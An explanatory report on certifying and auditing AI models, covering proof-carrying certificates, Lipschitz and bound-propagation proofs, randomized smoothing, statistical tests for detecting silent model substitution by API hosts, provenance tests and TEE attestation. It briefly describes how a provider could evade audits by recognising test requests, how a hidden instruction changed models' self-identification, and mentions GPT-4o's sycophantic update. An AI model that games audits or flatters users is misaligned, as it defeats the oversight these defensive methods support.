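A structural certificate proves a property of a model from its construction or its weights, so a buyer can check it without knowing how the model was trained. The idea comes from software. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) described how a computer could safely run a program from an untrusted source. The consumer first publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory. The producer supplies the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and the consumer verifies the proof with a small checker before running the program.

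Necula considered signatures weak protection here, because even a trusted person can make a mistake or act maliciously. A proof needs no signature, because the check will normally fail if someone tampers with the program or the proof. If the check still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy.

The producer does nearly all the work. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wrote several network traffic filters with safety proofs attached. Producing the proofs was the main difficulty. Checking one took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran without further safety checks.

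### From programs to neural networks

Many proofs about neural networks show that no input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. They assume such an input exists and derive a contradiction. Suppose a forbidden output would require x ≤ 3, y ≤ 2 and x + y ≥ 6. Adding the first two conditions gives x + y ≤ 5, which contradicts the third. The producer may have searched for a long time for the right conditions to combine, but the certificate is only a list of multipliers for those conditions (here 1, 1 and 1), and the checker only has to multiply and add. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes writing these multipliers as exact fractions, so that rounding can't cause the checker to miss an error.

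Proofs about real networks need many such contradictions. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The prover often has to treat the two cases separately, so the proof becomes a tree with a contradiction at the end of each branch. The checker can be simple even when the tree is enormous. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains why we can't expect short proofs in general. A single input that violates a property disproves it, but if every true property had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

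Checking proofs separately is useful because verifiers, the programs that search for them, are complicated and contain bugs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) warns that an attacker could exploit these bugs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the verifier NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one, and second-placed Vibecheck had none, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code. A buyer could hardly inspect a verifier line by line, but wouldn't need to if it produced proofs that a simpler program could check.

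The competition doesn't yet require a proof when a verifier reports that a property holds, but Ladner and colleagues call this requirement a longer-term goal. Some verifiers, such as Marabou, already produce proofs, but Marabou's original proof checker used ordinary rounded arithmetic, so users had to trust that code as well. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rebuilt it in a language that let them prove the checker correct. If a supplier offers only a verifier's positive result without a proof, a buyer who has the weights can run a second verifier and compare the results.

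### What a certificate contains

Suppose Larkfield runs a small network beside Tern that scores refund requests, and sends those with high scores to a human reviewer. A certificate for this network might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Property | If two requests differ only in the amount, the larger one never gets a lower score |
| Premises | The amount enters only through input 1, and the server runs this network unchanged |
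| Model hash | 8e42… |
| Proof | Every weight on a path from input 1 to the score is zero or positive, and no neuron's output falls when its input rises |
| Checker | A script that reads the signs of those weights and the types of neuron |

Haynes (2026) points out in *Decidable By Construction* that recording an obligation does not discharge it, so a list of properties that a model is supposed to have is not enough. Haynes would also have the certificate identify the verification procedure and whatever it depends on.

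The script can confirm the proof, but the buyer has to judge the property and the premises. In this example, a customer who splits a £900 claim into nine claims of £100 might avoid review without violating the property. The premises are false if the server runs a quantized copy. The premises should also specify the software and numerical precision. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a running network rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues note that results very close to a limit can depend on how the network rounds.

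### Properties fixed by the architecture

The property in the table is monotonicity, which means that if x and x′ are equal except that x′ has a larger amount, then f(x) ≤ f(x′). The rule about signs is sufficient but stricter than necessary. A network with some negative weights can still be monotone, but proving that takes a search. The 2026 competition included monotonicity questions about networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft components or estimate how many records a database query will return.

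Absent connections are even easier to check. If a network has no path from input i to the output, changing xᵢ cannot change f(x). A lender could use this to prove that its model doesn't read the field for an applicant's sex. But the model might still infer sex from other inputs, such as first name or occupation, so the proof doesn't establish that its decisions are fair.

A model has a symmetry if transforming its input transforms its output in a matching way. Haynes gives the formal condition as f(ρ_in(g)x) = ρ_out(g)f(x) for every permitted transformation g, where ρ_in and ρ_out describe how g acts on inputs and outputs. For example, if g turns a scene by 90 degrees, the model's predicted velocity should turn by 90 degrees too. A layer built out of rotations can still fail this condition. In three dimensions, a layer that always applies one fixed rotation generally fails, because the result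 of two rotations depends on their order.

### Bounds on how far outputs can move

Other certificates limit how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. A function has Lipschitz constant L if ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. For a linear layer with weight matrix W, the smallest possible L is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector.

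Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid but usually very loose bound for the whole network. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, even if no real input is stretched that much by every layer. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that training language models to have small constants reduces their accuracy and still gives certificates too weak to justify the loss.

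Bound propagation gives tighter limits because it covers only a chosen set of inputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, define the problem as checking whether a condition ψ(f(x)) holds for every input x in a set X. The verifier works through the network and computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. *Veriphi* (2026), for example, certifies a classifier's decision only if the lower limit for the correct class is above the upper limit for every other class.

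The simplest version of this method loses precision quickly. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's example, x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and a layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both results lie between −2 and 2, so a verifier that uses only these ranges gives a range of −4 to 4 for y₁ + y₂. But y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A method called CROWN avoids this imprecision by writing each limit as a linear function of the original inputs, so that x₂ cancels out.

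If the limits are still too loose, the verifier can return "unknown", or it can split the problem into cases and calculate tighter limits for each. Repeated splitting can in principle settle every question about a ReLU network, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Statistical certificates

Randomized smoothing works on larger networks because it only has to run them. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard result in 2019. From any classifier f they define a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f is most likely to choose after someone adds random noise to the input. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and f chooses the top class with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. Then g gives the same answer for every change to the input shorter than

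R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the producer estimates a lower limit from noisy copies of the input, often 100,000 of them, and accepts a small chance (say 0.1%) that the limit is wrong. A buyer should draw fresh noise, because the producer could have selected favourable samples. The certificate covers g, not f, so a provider who wants to rely on it has to run the model many times for each answer.

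Smoothing suits images better than text, because adding Gaussian noise to a word has no obvious meaning. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) uses another statistical method, which perturbs a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its input text. Like smoothing, it can handle larger models because it doesn't aim for certainty.

### The largest models verified so far

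The verification competition had 25 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) and 30 in 2026. The largest network in 2026 was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, in a benchmark that dates from 2022. The total score of the verifier α,β-CROWN shows that it earned points on every benchmark in the main track, so it must have settled at least some of the 18 questions about VGG-16, though perhaps with counterexamples instead of proofs. Most language models are transformers, but the competition's image classifiers built entirely as transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because their designers shrank them to make verification easier.

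In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) verified the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, from input to output. They know of no earlier result at that size. On the 355-million-parameter version, their method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes for each. Attacks found no counterexample in 90.9% of cases, so about half of all cases were neither certified nor refuted.

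These results are weaker than they sound. Zhang and colleagues' bounds for the whole of GPT-2 rely on an error that they estimated from samples and doubled for safety. They found no counterexample in 450 checks, but they haven't proved that the real error can't be larger. The changes they certified were tiny, at about 3–7% of the distance between a word fragment and its nearest alternative, so the certificates don't cover changing even one word of a prompt. Kimi K3 is also nearly 8,000 times the size of the larger GPT-2.

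Adding hardware solves only part of the problem. Vorobyov and Ilyushin halved peak memory per GPU by splitting the calculation across two, but the limits became much looser for deeper networks. A second method kept the limits identical and saved 34–39%. The number of possible texts is a bigger obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of ten fragments. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* concludes that a verifier can't go through the permitted inputs one by one, so it needs a compact description of them, such as a pattern they all match.

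Small models that work alongside a large one are more realistic candidates. One benchmark in the 2026 competition has two classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. One detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other is meant to help medical chatbots avoid giving harmful advice. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew a box around the resulting embeddings. Verifiers must prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Larkfield could certify a filter like this for Tern. The proof wouldn't cover a rewording whose embedding fell outside the box, or errors in the larger model that produces the embeddings.

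### What survives an update

A certificate contains a hash of the model, so the buyer needs a new certificate after any update. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) argues that verification must either allow for a learning system's future changes or proceed step by step as the system changes. How much of the proof the producer has to redo depends on what it relied on.

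| Certificate | What an update must preserve | Consumer's check |
|---|---|---|
| Absent connection | The zeros in the weight matrices | Look for nonzero values in those positions |
| Monotonicity by signs | No negative weights on the relevant paths | Read the signs again |
| Bound propagation | Nothing simple | Check a new proof, which may reuse parts of the old one |
| Randomized smoothing | The same answer on nearly all noisy inputs | Sample again, comparing the two versions |

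Haynes proves a general form of the first row, called support invariance. The support S of a set of weights is the set of positions that may hold nonzero values. An update replaces the weights W with W′ = W − ηĝ, where ĝ is the update's direction and η is its size. If W and ĝ are both zero everywhere outside S, then so is W′, because zero minus zero is zero. Any multiplication that could be skipped because of those zeros can therefore still be skipped after any number of such updates.

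Haynes's example comes from geometric algebra, a system for calculating with directions and rotations. In three dimensions, a general quantity has eight components: one plain number, three directions, three oriented planes and one volume. Multiplying two such quantities can take 8 × 8 = 64 products of components. If the model's design allows only the three plane components in each quantity, 3 × 3 = 9 products remain. Support invariance guarantees that restricted updates never reintroduce the other 55.

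The training software has to enforce the restriction, since an ordinary update can put nonzero values anywhere. Haynes acknowledges that existing programs that skip the zeros get the same savings. The proposal differs by carrying the proof forward in its version records. A changed calculation would still need new evidence of numerical accuracy. The framework as a whole is untested, and Haynes specifies experiments to evaluate it but reports no results.

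When a proof depends on the exact weights, some of the work may still be reusable after an update. In 2023, Shubham Ugare and colleagues introduced IVAN, a verifier that starts from the way the old proof split the problem into cases. Most of those splits are still useful after a small change to the weights, so IVAN drops the ones that helped least and checks the remaining cases against the new network. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times faster than starting again for small image classifiers and 3.8 times faster for a set of networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. The result is a complete proof about the new version, so the buyer can rely on it as much as on a proof made from scratch.

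Randomized smoothing certificates can be reused in a similar way. If the old model chose the top class on at least 99% of noisy inputs, and the new model disagrees with it on at most 1%, then the new model chooses that class on at least 98%. With σ = 0.5, the certified distance shrinks from 1.16 to 1.03. The producer must still measure the disagreement by sampling, but this can take fewer samples than a new certificate.

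### A worked example: bounding a small change

Suppose Tern also has a classifier that sorts customers' messages by topic, and Larkfield updates only its last layer. That layer turns 100 internal values, written as a vector x, into one score per topic. The old scores are Wx and the new ones are (W + D)x. If D has a spectral norm of 0.02 and x is never longer than 10, then

‖Dx‖ ≤ 0.02 × 10 = 0.2,

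so the whole list of scores moves by a distance of at most 0.2.

The classifier picks the topic with the highest score, so its decision changes only if another score overtakes that one. In the worst case, the top score falls by 0.141 and the runner-up rises by 0.141, which uses the entire distance of 0.2 because 0.141² + 0.141² ≈ 0.2². This narrows the gap between them by √2 × 0.2, or about 0.283, so any message whose top score led by more than 0.283 keeps its topic.

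The architecture itself can set the limit on x. Layer normalization, a standard step in transformers, rescales a list of d values so that their squares add up to d, a fact that Zhang and colleagues also use. With 100 values, the Euclidean length is therefore 10, provided the model doesn't rescale them again afterwards.

A customer who has both sets of weights can subtract one from the other and compute the norm of the difference in seconds, then look up the margins on past messages. If 95% had a margin above 0.283, the customer would know without running the new version that it would give those messages the same topics, and would need to retest only the other 5%.

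The method works much worse if the updated layer is deep inside the network, because later layers can magnify the change. The factor of 1,024 from ten further layers turns 0.2 into about 205, which is probably far larger than any margin.

A matching hash of the base weights does not limit how much an adapter update can change the model's behaviour. A common type of adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, to a layer's weights W, so that the layer computes (W + BA)x. If BA has a spectral norm of 5, the scores in this example could move by as much as 50. BA also tends to have nonzero values throughout, so an unrestricted adapter can create a connection that an earlier certificate had ruled out. The buyer should therefore calculate the norm of BA from the adapter file and check for new connections.

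### Can anyone prove that an AI system is safe?

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a research programme called guaranteed safe AI. It combines a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, with a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't, assuming the world model is accurate. They mainly argue that tests can reveal failures but can't rule them out in untested situations, so testing is not enough when a failure could be catastrophic.

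Critics reply that the properties people most want have no formal statement. A definition of honesty would have to specify what a model believes, what its sentences mean, and when a true sentence misleads a particular reader. To prove that the GPT-4o update of April 2025 was not sycophantic, OpenAI would first have needed a mathematical definition of sycophancy. Seshia and colleagues found that even a much simpler task, distinguishing humans from other objects on the road, has no obvious specification. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, adds that proving a specification holds doesn't show that it was the right one.

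Seshia, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, had earlier suggested a partial answer with Sadigh and Sastry, which was to specify the behaviour of the whole system and leave the learned component unspecified. It is easy to state that a car must keep a minimum distance from every object, even though nobody can define "human" for its camera. This approach still requires a model of the surroundings, and the three acknowledge that for rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables. For a chatbot, the surroundings include how people react to what they read, which is even harder to model.

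The approach works best for actions with clear rules. Larkfield could require Tern to refund exactly the price paid, and only to the original card. Gabbay proposes that an AI agent attach a cryptographic proof of this kind to each action before anyone accepts it. The method turns the rule into an equation. If a is the refund, p the price, c the number of the card receiving the money and d the number of the original card, the rule holds exactly when (a − p)² + (c − d)² = 0. Gabbay has so far only outlined the approach, leaving questions of specification, auditing and deployment open.

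Larkfield could also enforce the rule with a small conventional program between Tern and the payment system. A proof about that program would not depend on Tern's weights, so it would still hold after every update to the model. The proof would cover only refunds, and Tern could still give customers wrong advice about their rights.

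## Checking a hosted model without the provider's help

Customers of a hosted model can't check its weights, so they can examine only its answers and the labels that come with them.

### Names, snapshots and fingerprints

A model's name is the simplest label to check, but similar names can work differently. OpenAI can point "gpt-4o" to a different snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-6" always refers to one fixed snapshot, and any updated version gets a new name. The older "claude-sonnet-4-5" points to the latest dated snapshot of that version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists only one snapshot, the undated "gpt-6-astra", so a buyer should ask whether that name will ever point to a different one.

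Even a fixed snapshot covers only part of the served configuration. Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind a model name, but it may change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic. If a previously stable model starts to behave differently, the company considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause, but customers can't confirm this from the name.

OpenAI has also offered a more detailed label, the system fingerprint, which it returns with each answer on some endpoints. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes the fingerprint as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings. The company expected infrastructure updates to change it perhaps "a few times a year".

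To check how stable these fingerprints are, Ristea and Mavroudis recorded 69,600 of them between 11 March and 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent requests in batches of 100 from one account, always with the same prompt and random seed. They also kept the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, at 0, the minimum. Any variation therefore had to come from OpenAI's side.

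| Model name | Share of responses with the commonest fingerprint | Number of different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Even for the most stable name, two responses picked at random from the two months would have the same fingerprint less than 19% of the time. Judged by the fingerprint, none of the names, dated or undated, had referential stability.

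But a changed fingerprint doesn't necessarily mean that the weights changed. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what goes into the fingerprint, and a request could return a different one just by reaching a server with different hardware or software. The study counted fingerprints but did not measure whether answers changed when the fingerprint did. A matching fingerprint is also weak evidence that the weights are unchanged, since Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, warns that answers can vary even when the seed and fingerprint are the same.

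The fingerprints were more useful for identifying which snapshot a movable name pointed to. "gpt-4o" shared 121 of them with "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", or 94% of the dated name's total, which fits OpenAI's statement that "gpt-4o" pointed to the August snapshot. The other two dated GPT-4o names shared none with any other name. Customers may soon be unable to make this comparison. OpenAI marks the fingerprint field as deprecated on its *Chat* reference page, and Ristea and Mavroudis note that its newer Responses interface doesn't return the field.

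### Comparing answers with a reference

Customers can also test the answers themselves, using ordinary prompts. A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, so two answers from the same model usually differ, and the customer has to compare whole collections:

1. Collect reference answers. For an open-weight model, these can come from a local copy of the published weights. For a closed model, they can only be earlier answers from the same API, so the test can reveal a change but not whether the model was the right one to begin with.
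2. Send the same prompts to the API with the same settings.
3. Calculate how far apart the two collections are.
4. Work out how large a distance chance alone would produce, and raise an alarm only above a level that an unchanged model would exceed, say, 5% of the time.

That 5% is the false-alarm rate. The test's power is the probability of detecting a real difference in the model, which depends on how large the difference is.

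*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) measures the distance by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. "The bank opened in Paris" and "The bank closed in Paris" agree at four positions out of five, if each word is one token. Let *a* be the average agreement between pairs of API answers, *b* the average between pairs of reference answers, and *c* the average between an API answer and a reference answer. The distance is *a* + *b* − 2*c*. For two identical models, all three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. If *a* and *b* are 12 and *c* is 10, the distance is 4. To judge whether 4 is large, the tester shuffles the answers between the two collections many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 4 or more, the test flags a difference between the API and the reference model.

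With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. It also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A buyer can therefore detect an update aimed at one subject from answers about another.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each one of four Llama models at one of nine hosting companies. They flagged 11, when chance alone should have produced fewer than one, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's endpoints all passed, although the company had disclosed that it used quantization, so a pass does not prove that a host runs the original weights. (Liang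 co-founded Together AI, as the paper discloses.)

These repeated prompts might let the provider detect the audit. Xiaoyuan Zhu and colleagues proposed a test in 2025 that needs only one API answer per prompt. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the auditor typically generates 100 answers to each prompt on a local copy of the model, then ranks the API's answer among them by its probability under the local model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so ranks clustered at one end suggest a difference.

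### Watching one endpoint over time

Hourly checks are too expensive if each one requires hundreds of long answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method that looks only at the first token of each answer, and uses only prompts where two tokens are tied as the model's first choice.

A model gives each possible token a score *z* and picks it with probability proportional to e^(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Suppose two tokens are tied, and an update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the odds go from even to e^0.01, or about 1.01 to 1, a change nobody would notice in a few samples. At a temperature of 0.001, they become e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, and the other token almost never appears. If one token had been well ahead before the update, the same change in score would have no visible effect.

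Rounding and small variations in the servers' calculations make exact ties common enough to use, though they would otherwise be extremely rare. The researchers found at least one prompt with such a tie for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. Their method samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, then three times each at every check. Three draws from an even tie give the same token every time with probability 1/4, so using a single prompt would cause many false alarms. Averaging over five prompts reduces them.

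In tests on nine small open models, the new method scored a changed model higher than an unchanged one 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the next-best method that uses only text. When the change was a single step of fine-tuning, the new method's figure was 87%. Hourly checks with either method would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, showing that on 29 January the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The researchers suggested a possible explanation for two more, but the causes of the other five are unknown. A test this sensitive can also detect new hardware or software that makes no practical difference to the customer.

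### Detecting a cheaper substitute

A provider can save money by answering only some requests with a cheaper model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried to detect this and mostly failed. Classifiers trained to tell a model's answers from those of its quantized copy did no better than guessing. Model Equality Testing detected 8-bit copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time, even when the copy answered every request. Gao and colleagues reported a much higher median detection rate, perhaps because their tests included larger changes. For 70-billion-parameter models, the detection rate fell to about 5% when the quantized copy wrote one answer in five, which is no higher than the false-alarm rate for an unchanged model.

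Simpler checks were no better. When the researchers asked models to identify themselves, a hidden instruction to claim to be Llama usually changed the answer. Even with random word choice switched off, answers from several APIs never exactly matched those from a local copy of the model. Log probabilities, which reflect how likely each token was under the model, gave a much stronger signal. But the auditor needs the original weights for comparison, and four of the 11 providers surveyed in March 2025 did not return log probabilities.

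Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed an audit specifically for partial substitution. They work for a company, TokenRhythm Technologies. The auditor sends 200 different prompts and scores each answer using a local copy of the claimed model:

1. For each token, calculate its surprise (minus the logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it) and subtract the average surprise the model would expect at that point.
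2. Add up these differences and divide by their expected standard deviation. A score above 3 means that the claimed model would rarely write such an answer.
3. Choose the temperature at which the 200 scores add up to roughly zero. If an honest provider uses a higher temperature, all its answers become more surprising together, and this step cancels most of the shift.
4. Count the scores still above 3, and raise an alarm if there are more than honest use of the model would normally produce.

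To set the limit in step 4, the researchers ran the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate settings and used the most lenient result. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was seven. A provider that replaces 10% of the answers sends about 20 substitutes, so more than a third of them have to stand out to exceed the limit.

An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and needed two to eight minutes on a GPU. Across 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. Detection depended heavily on the substitute:

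| Claimed model and answer length | Substitute | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B from another host | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B from another host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B, long | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

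In the third and fourth rows, the substitute is the same model from two different hosts, yet the audit easily detects one and almost never detects the other, even with 400 requests. A buyer can't assume that the detection rate for one copy of a substitute applies to another. The figures come from mixtures the researchers made, not from providers caught cheating. Zhu's test and Model Equality Testing detected none of the 10% substitutions on short answers, but Mei and colleagues had adapted both tests to their own setup.

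### Where the tests fail

Small changes to a hosted model often go undetected. Endpoints that disclosed that they used 4-bit weights passed API-TAIL on short answers, and Model Equality Testing was much less likely to detect 16-bit copies of 32-bit models than stronger quantization.

An audit can miss rare substitutions because its sample may not include any. If a provider replaces 1% of answers, the chance that 200 requests include no substitute is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, and no analysis of those answers can then reveal the substitution. Mixed results can also come from accidents. Chauvin and colleagues report that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and that at their peak the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

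Undocumented settings cause false alarms. Some providers discourage a model from repeating words, which makes its answers look less typical. Without calibration for such settings, Mei and colleagues' test would have flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits. Even the full version of the test flagged a provider that documented adding its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. That provider may well have been running the right model. Benchmark scores have a similar weakness. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider that doesn't disclose its temperature can blame a low score on a high temperature.

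A dishonest provider could also recognise the audit's requests and send only those to the genuine model. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some of the prompts so that others can repeat the check, and keeping the rest secret and replacing them regularly. If responses to the secret prompts change but responses to the public ones don't, the provider has probably adapted to the public set. The auditor should also vary accounts, locations and patterns of use. These precautions make evasion harder, but a provider that identifies every audit request can still pass. Ruling this out requires evidence from inside the provider's system, such as hardware attestation.

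### Testing a declared parent

Version records also contain claims about a model's ancestry. Suppose Larkfield states that it built Tern on a particular open-weight model. An auditor who has both sets of weights can test whether the two models are related.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Sally Zhu, Ahmed Ahmed, Rohith Kuditipudi and Percy Liang, 2025) describes such a test. The neurons within a layer can swap places, along with their connections, without affecting the model's answers. If two models began training from separate random weights, there is no reason for the tenth neuron in one to resemble the tenth neuron in the other. Fine-tuning normally leaves the order intact. The auditor measures how well the neurons match position by position, then shuffles one model's neurons, say, 999 times and measures the match after each shuffle. Independent models have a 1 in 1,000 chance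 of matching better in the original order than in every shuffle. The test correctly identified every related pair among 21 open-weight models.

A developer could defeat this version by shuffling the neurons before release. To handle this, a second test first matches neurons by how they respond to text, but it doesn't give an exact probability. Neither test shows which model came first or rules out that both descend from a third. A distilled model would also look independent of its teacher if it started from fresh random weights.

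A customer of a hosted model sees only its outputs. Gao and colleagues compared 13 models and found that those from the same family usually gave more similar answers than those of the same size. But they attribute the similarity to training data, which two developers could share without either copying the other's weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), by Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena, addresses this by checking whether a suspected child's outputs match its supposed parent's more often than unrelated models' outputs do. In trials on more than 600 models, the test identified 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of its positive results were correct. The largest models tested had only 4 billion parameters.

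The parent model's developer may be able to give a clearer answer. Ristea and Mavroudis describe watermarks that an owner plants by training a model to respond recognisably to secret inputs. The responses are meant to survive fine-tuning, quantization and distillation. A customer could ask the developer to try the secret inputs on Tern, without needing Larkfield's cooperation.

### What a customer can say afterwards

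After an alarm, a customer can report that the answers differed from the reference by more than chance would normally explain, and should include the test's false-alarm rate. The alarm doesn't show what changed, whether the provider was dishonest, or whether the model got worse. One alarm may mean little if the customer tests often. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate will produce about 18 alarms a year for a model that never changes. If the customer repeats the test with fresh answers after each alarm and counts only alarms that recur, the number falls to about one a year.

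If the test raises no alarm, the customer can say only that it detected no change, and should add how likely it was to detect a particular change. For an API-TAIL audit of Qwen3.8-27B with 200 short answers, the customer might report that the audit would almost certainly have detected DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash writing 10% of the answers, but would have detected Qwen3.6-27B doing so only about a third of the time. Without such figures, readers learn very little from "no change detected", because a test that never raises an alarm would give the same result.

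Customers of a closed model can estimate these figures by mixing answers from a cheaper model into their saved reference answers and running the test on the mixture. The report should also record the account, region and dates of the test, since a provider may serve other customers differently or change the model later.

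## Checking a hosted model with hardware attestation or proofs of inference

To rule out special treatment of audit requests, a customer needs evidence about the machine that answers each request, or about the answer itself. Protected hardware can report which software it is running, and a mathematical proof can show that a particular model computed a particular answer.

The hardware method relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs), the parts of a processor that isolate a program from the machine's operator. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes a TEE as separating those who run the chip, those who secure it and those who control the data. A cloud company can own the server and Intel can vouch for the chip, but neither should be able to read the customer's prompts.

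### One attested request

Suppose a bank uses Tern to answer complaints, and Larkfield runs Tern inside a TEE. The exchange below follows the outline that Mortensen (2025) gives in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute*, with a random number added to prove that the report is new:

1. When the server starts, the processor hashes the software that it loads into the TEE. This hash is called the measurement. The software then creates a key pair and keeps the private key inside the TEE.
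2. The bank's program, the client, asks for evidence and sends a random number.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the random number and a hash of the TEE's public key.
4. The client checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the random number is its own, and that the measurement is one it accepts.
5. The client encrypts the complaint with the public key and sends it.

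Without the random number, Larkfield could replay an old report. The report has to include the public key because, as Mortensen points out, a server could otherwise present reassuring claims and then ask the client to encrypt its data with someone else's key. Large language models usually run on a GPU, which has its own protected mode and signed report, so the client has to check that report as well.

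The bank also needs to know which measurement to accept. If Larkfield publishes its source code and a reproducible build, an auditor can compile the code and calculate the measurement. Otherwise the bank has to rely on a published value, preferably one in a transparency log.

### Binding the report to the weights

The measurement covers the software at startup, but a server normally reads the weights from disk later. A host could pass the check and then load a quantized copy. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts open-weight models in TEEs, prevents this with an open-source tool called Modelwrap.

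Modelwrap puts the model's files into a read-only disk image, divides the image into 4 KB blocks, and builds a Merkle tree over them. A 140 GB model has about 34 million blocks, and the tree's root is 32 bytes. Tinfoil puts this root in the operating system's startup settings, which the processor includes in its measurement. The signed report therefore commits to the weights before the server reads them.

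The operating system enforces the commitment with dm-verity, a Linux feature that Android phones also use to detect tampering. Each time the server reads a block, dm-verity hashes it and follows the tree up to the root. Each hash in the tree covers up to 128 hashes on the level below, so four levels are enough for a 140 GB model. If the result doesn't match the root, the read fails.

Tinfoil argues that an ordinary model signature is weaker than dm-verity, because the host could change the disk after someone has checked the signature. With dm-verity, each read triggers a new check. This protection ends once the weights are in the GPU's memory, where the GPU's own protected mode has to protect them.

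The tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the image, or 1.1 GB for a 140 GB model. Building the image for Kimi K2 (554 GB) took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. In the worst case, with nothing already in the server's memory, loading from a fast disk took about 80% longer. This delay normally occurs only when the server starts, and the model then answers at full speed.

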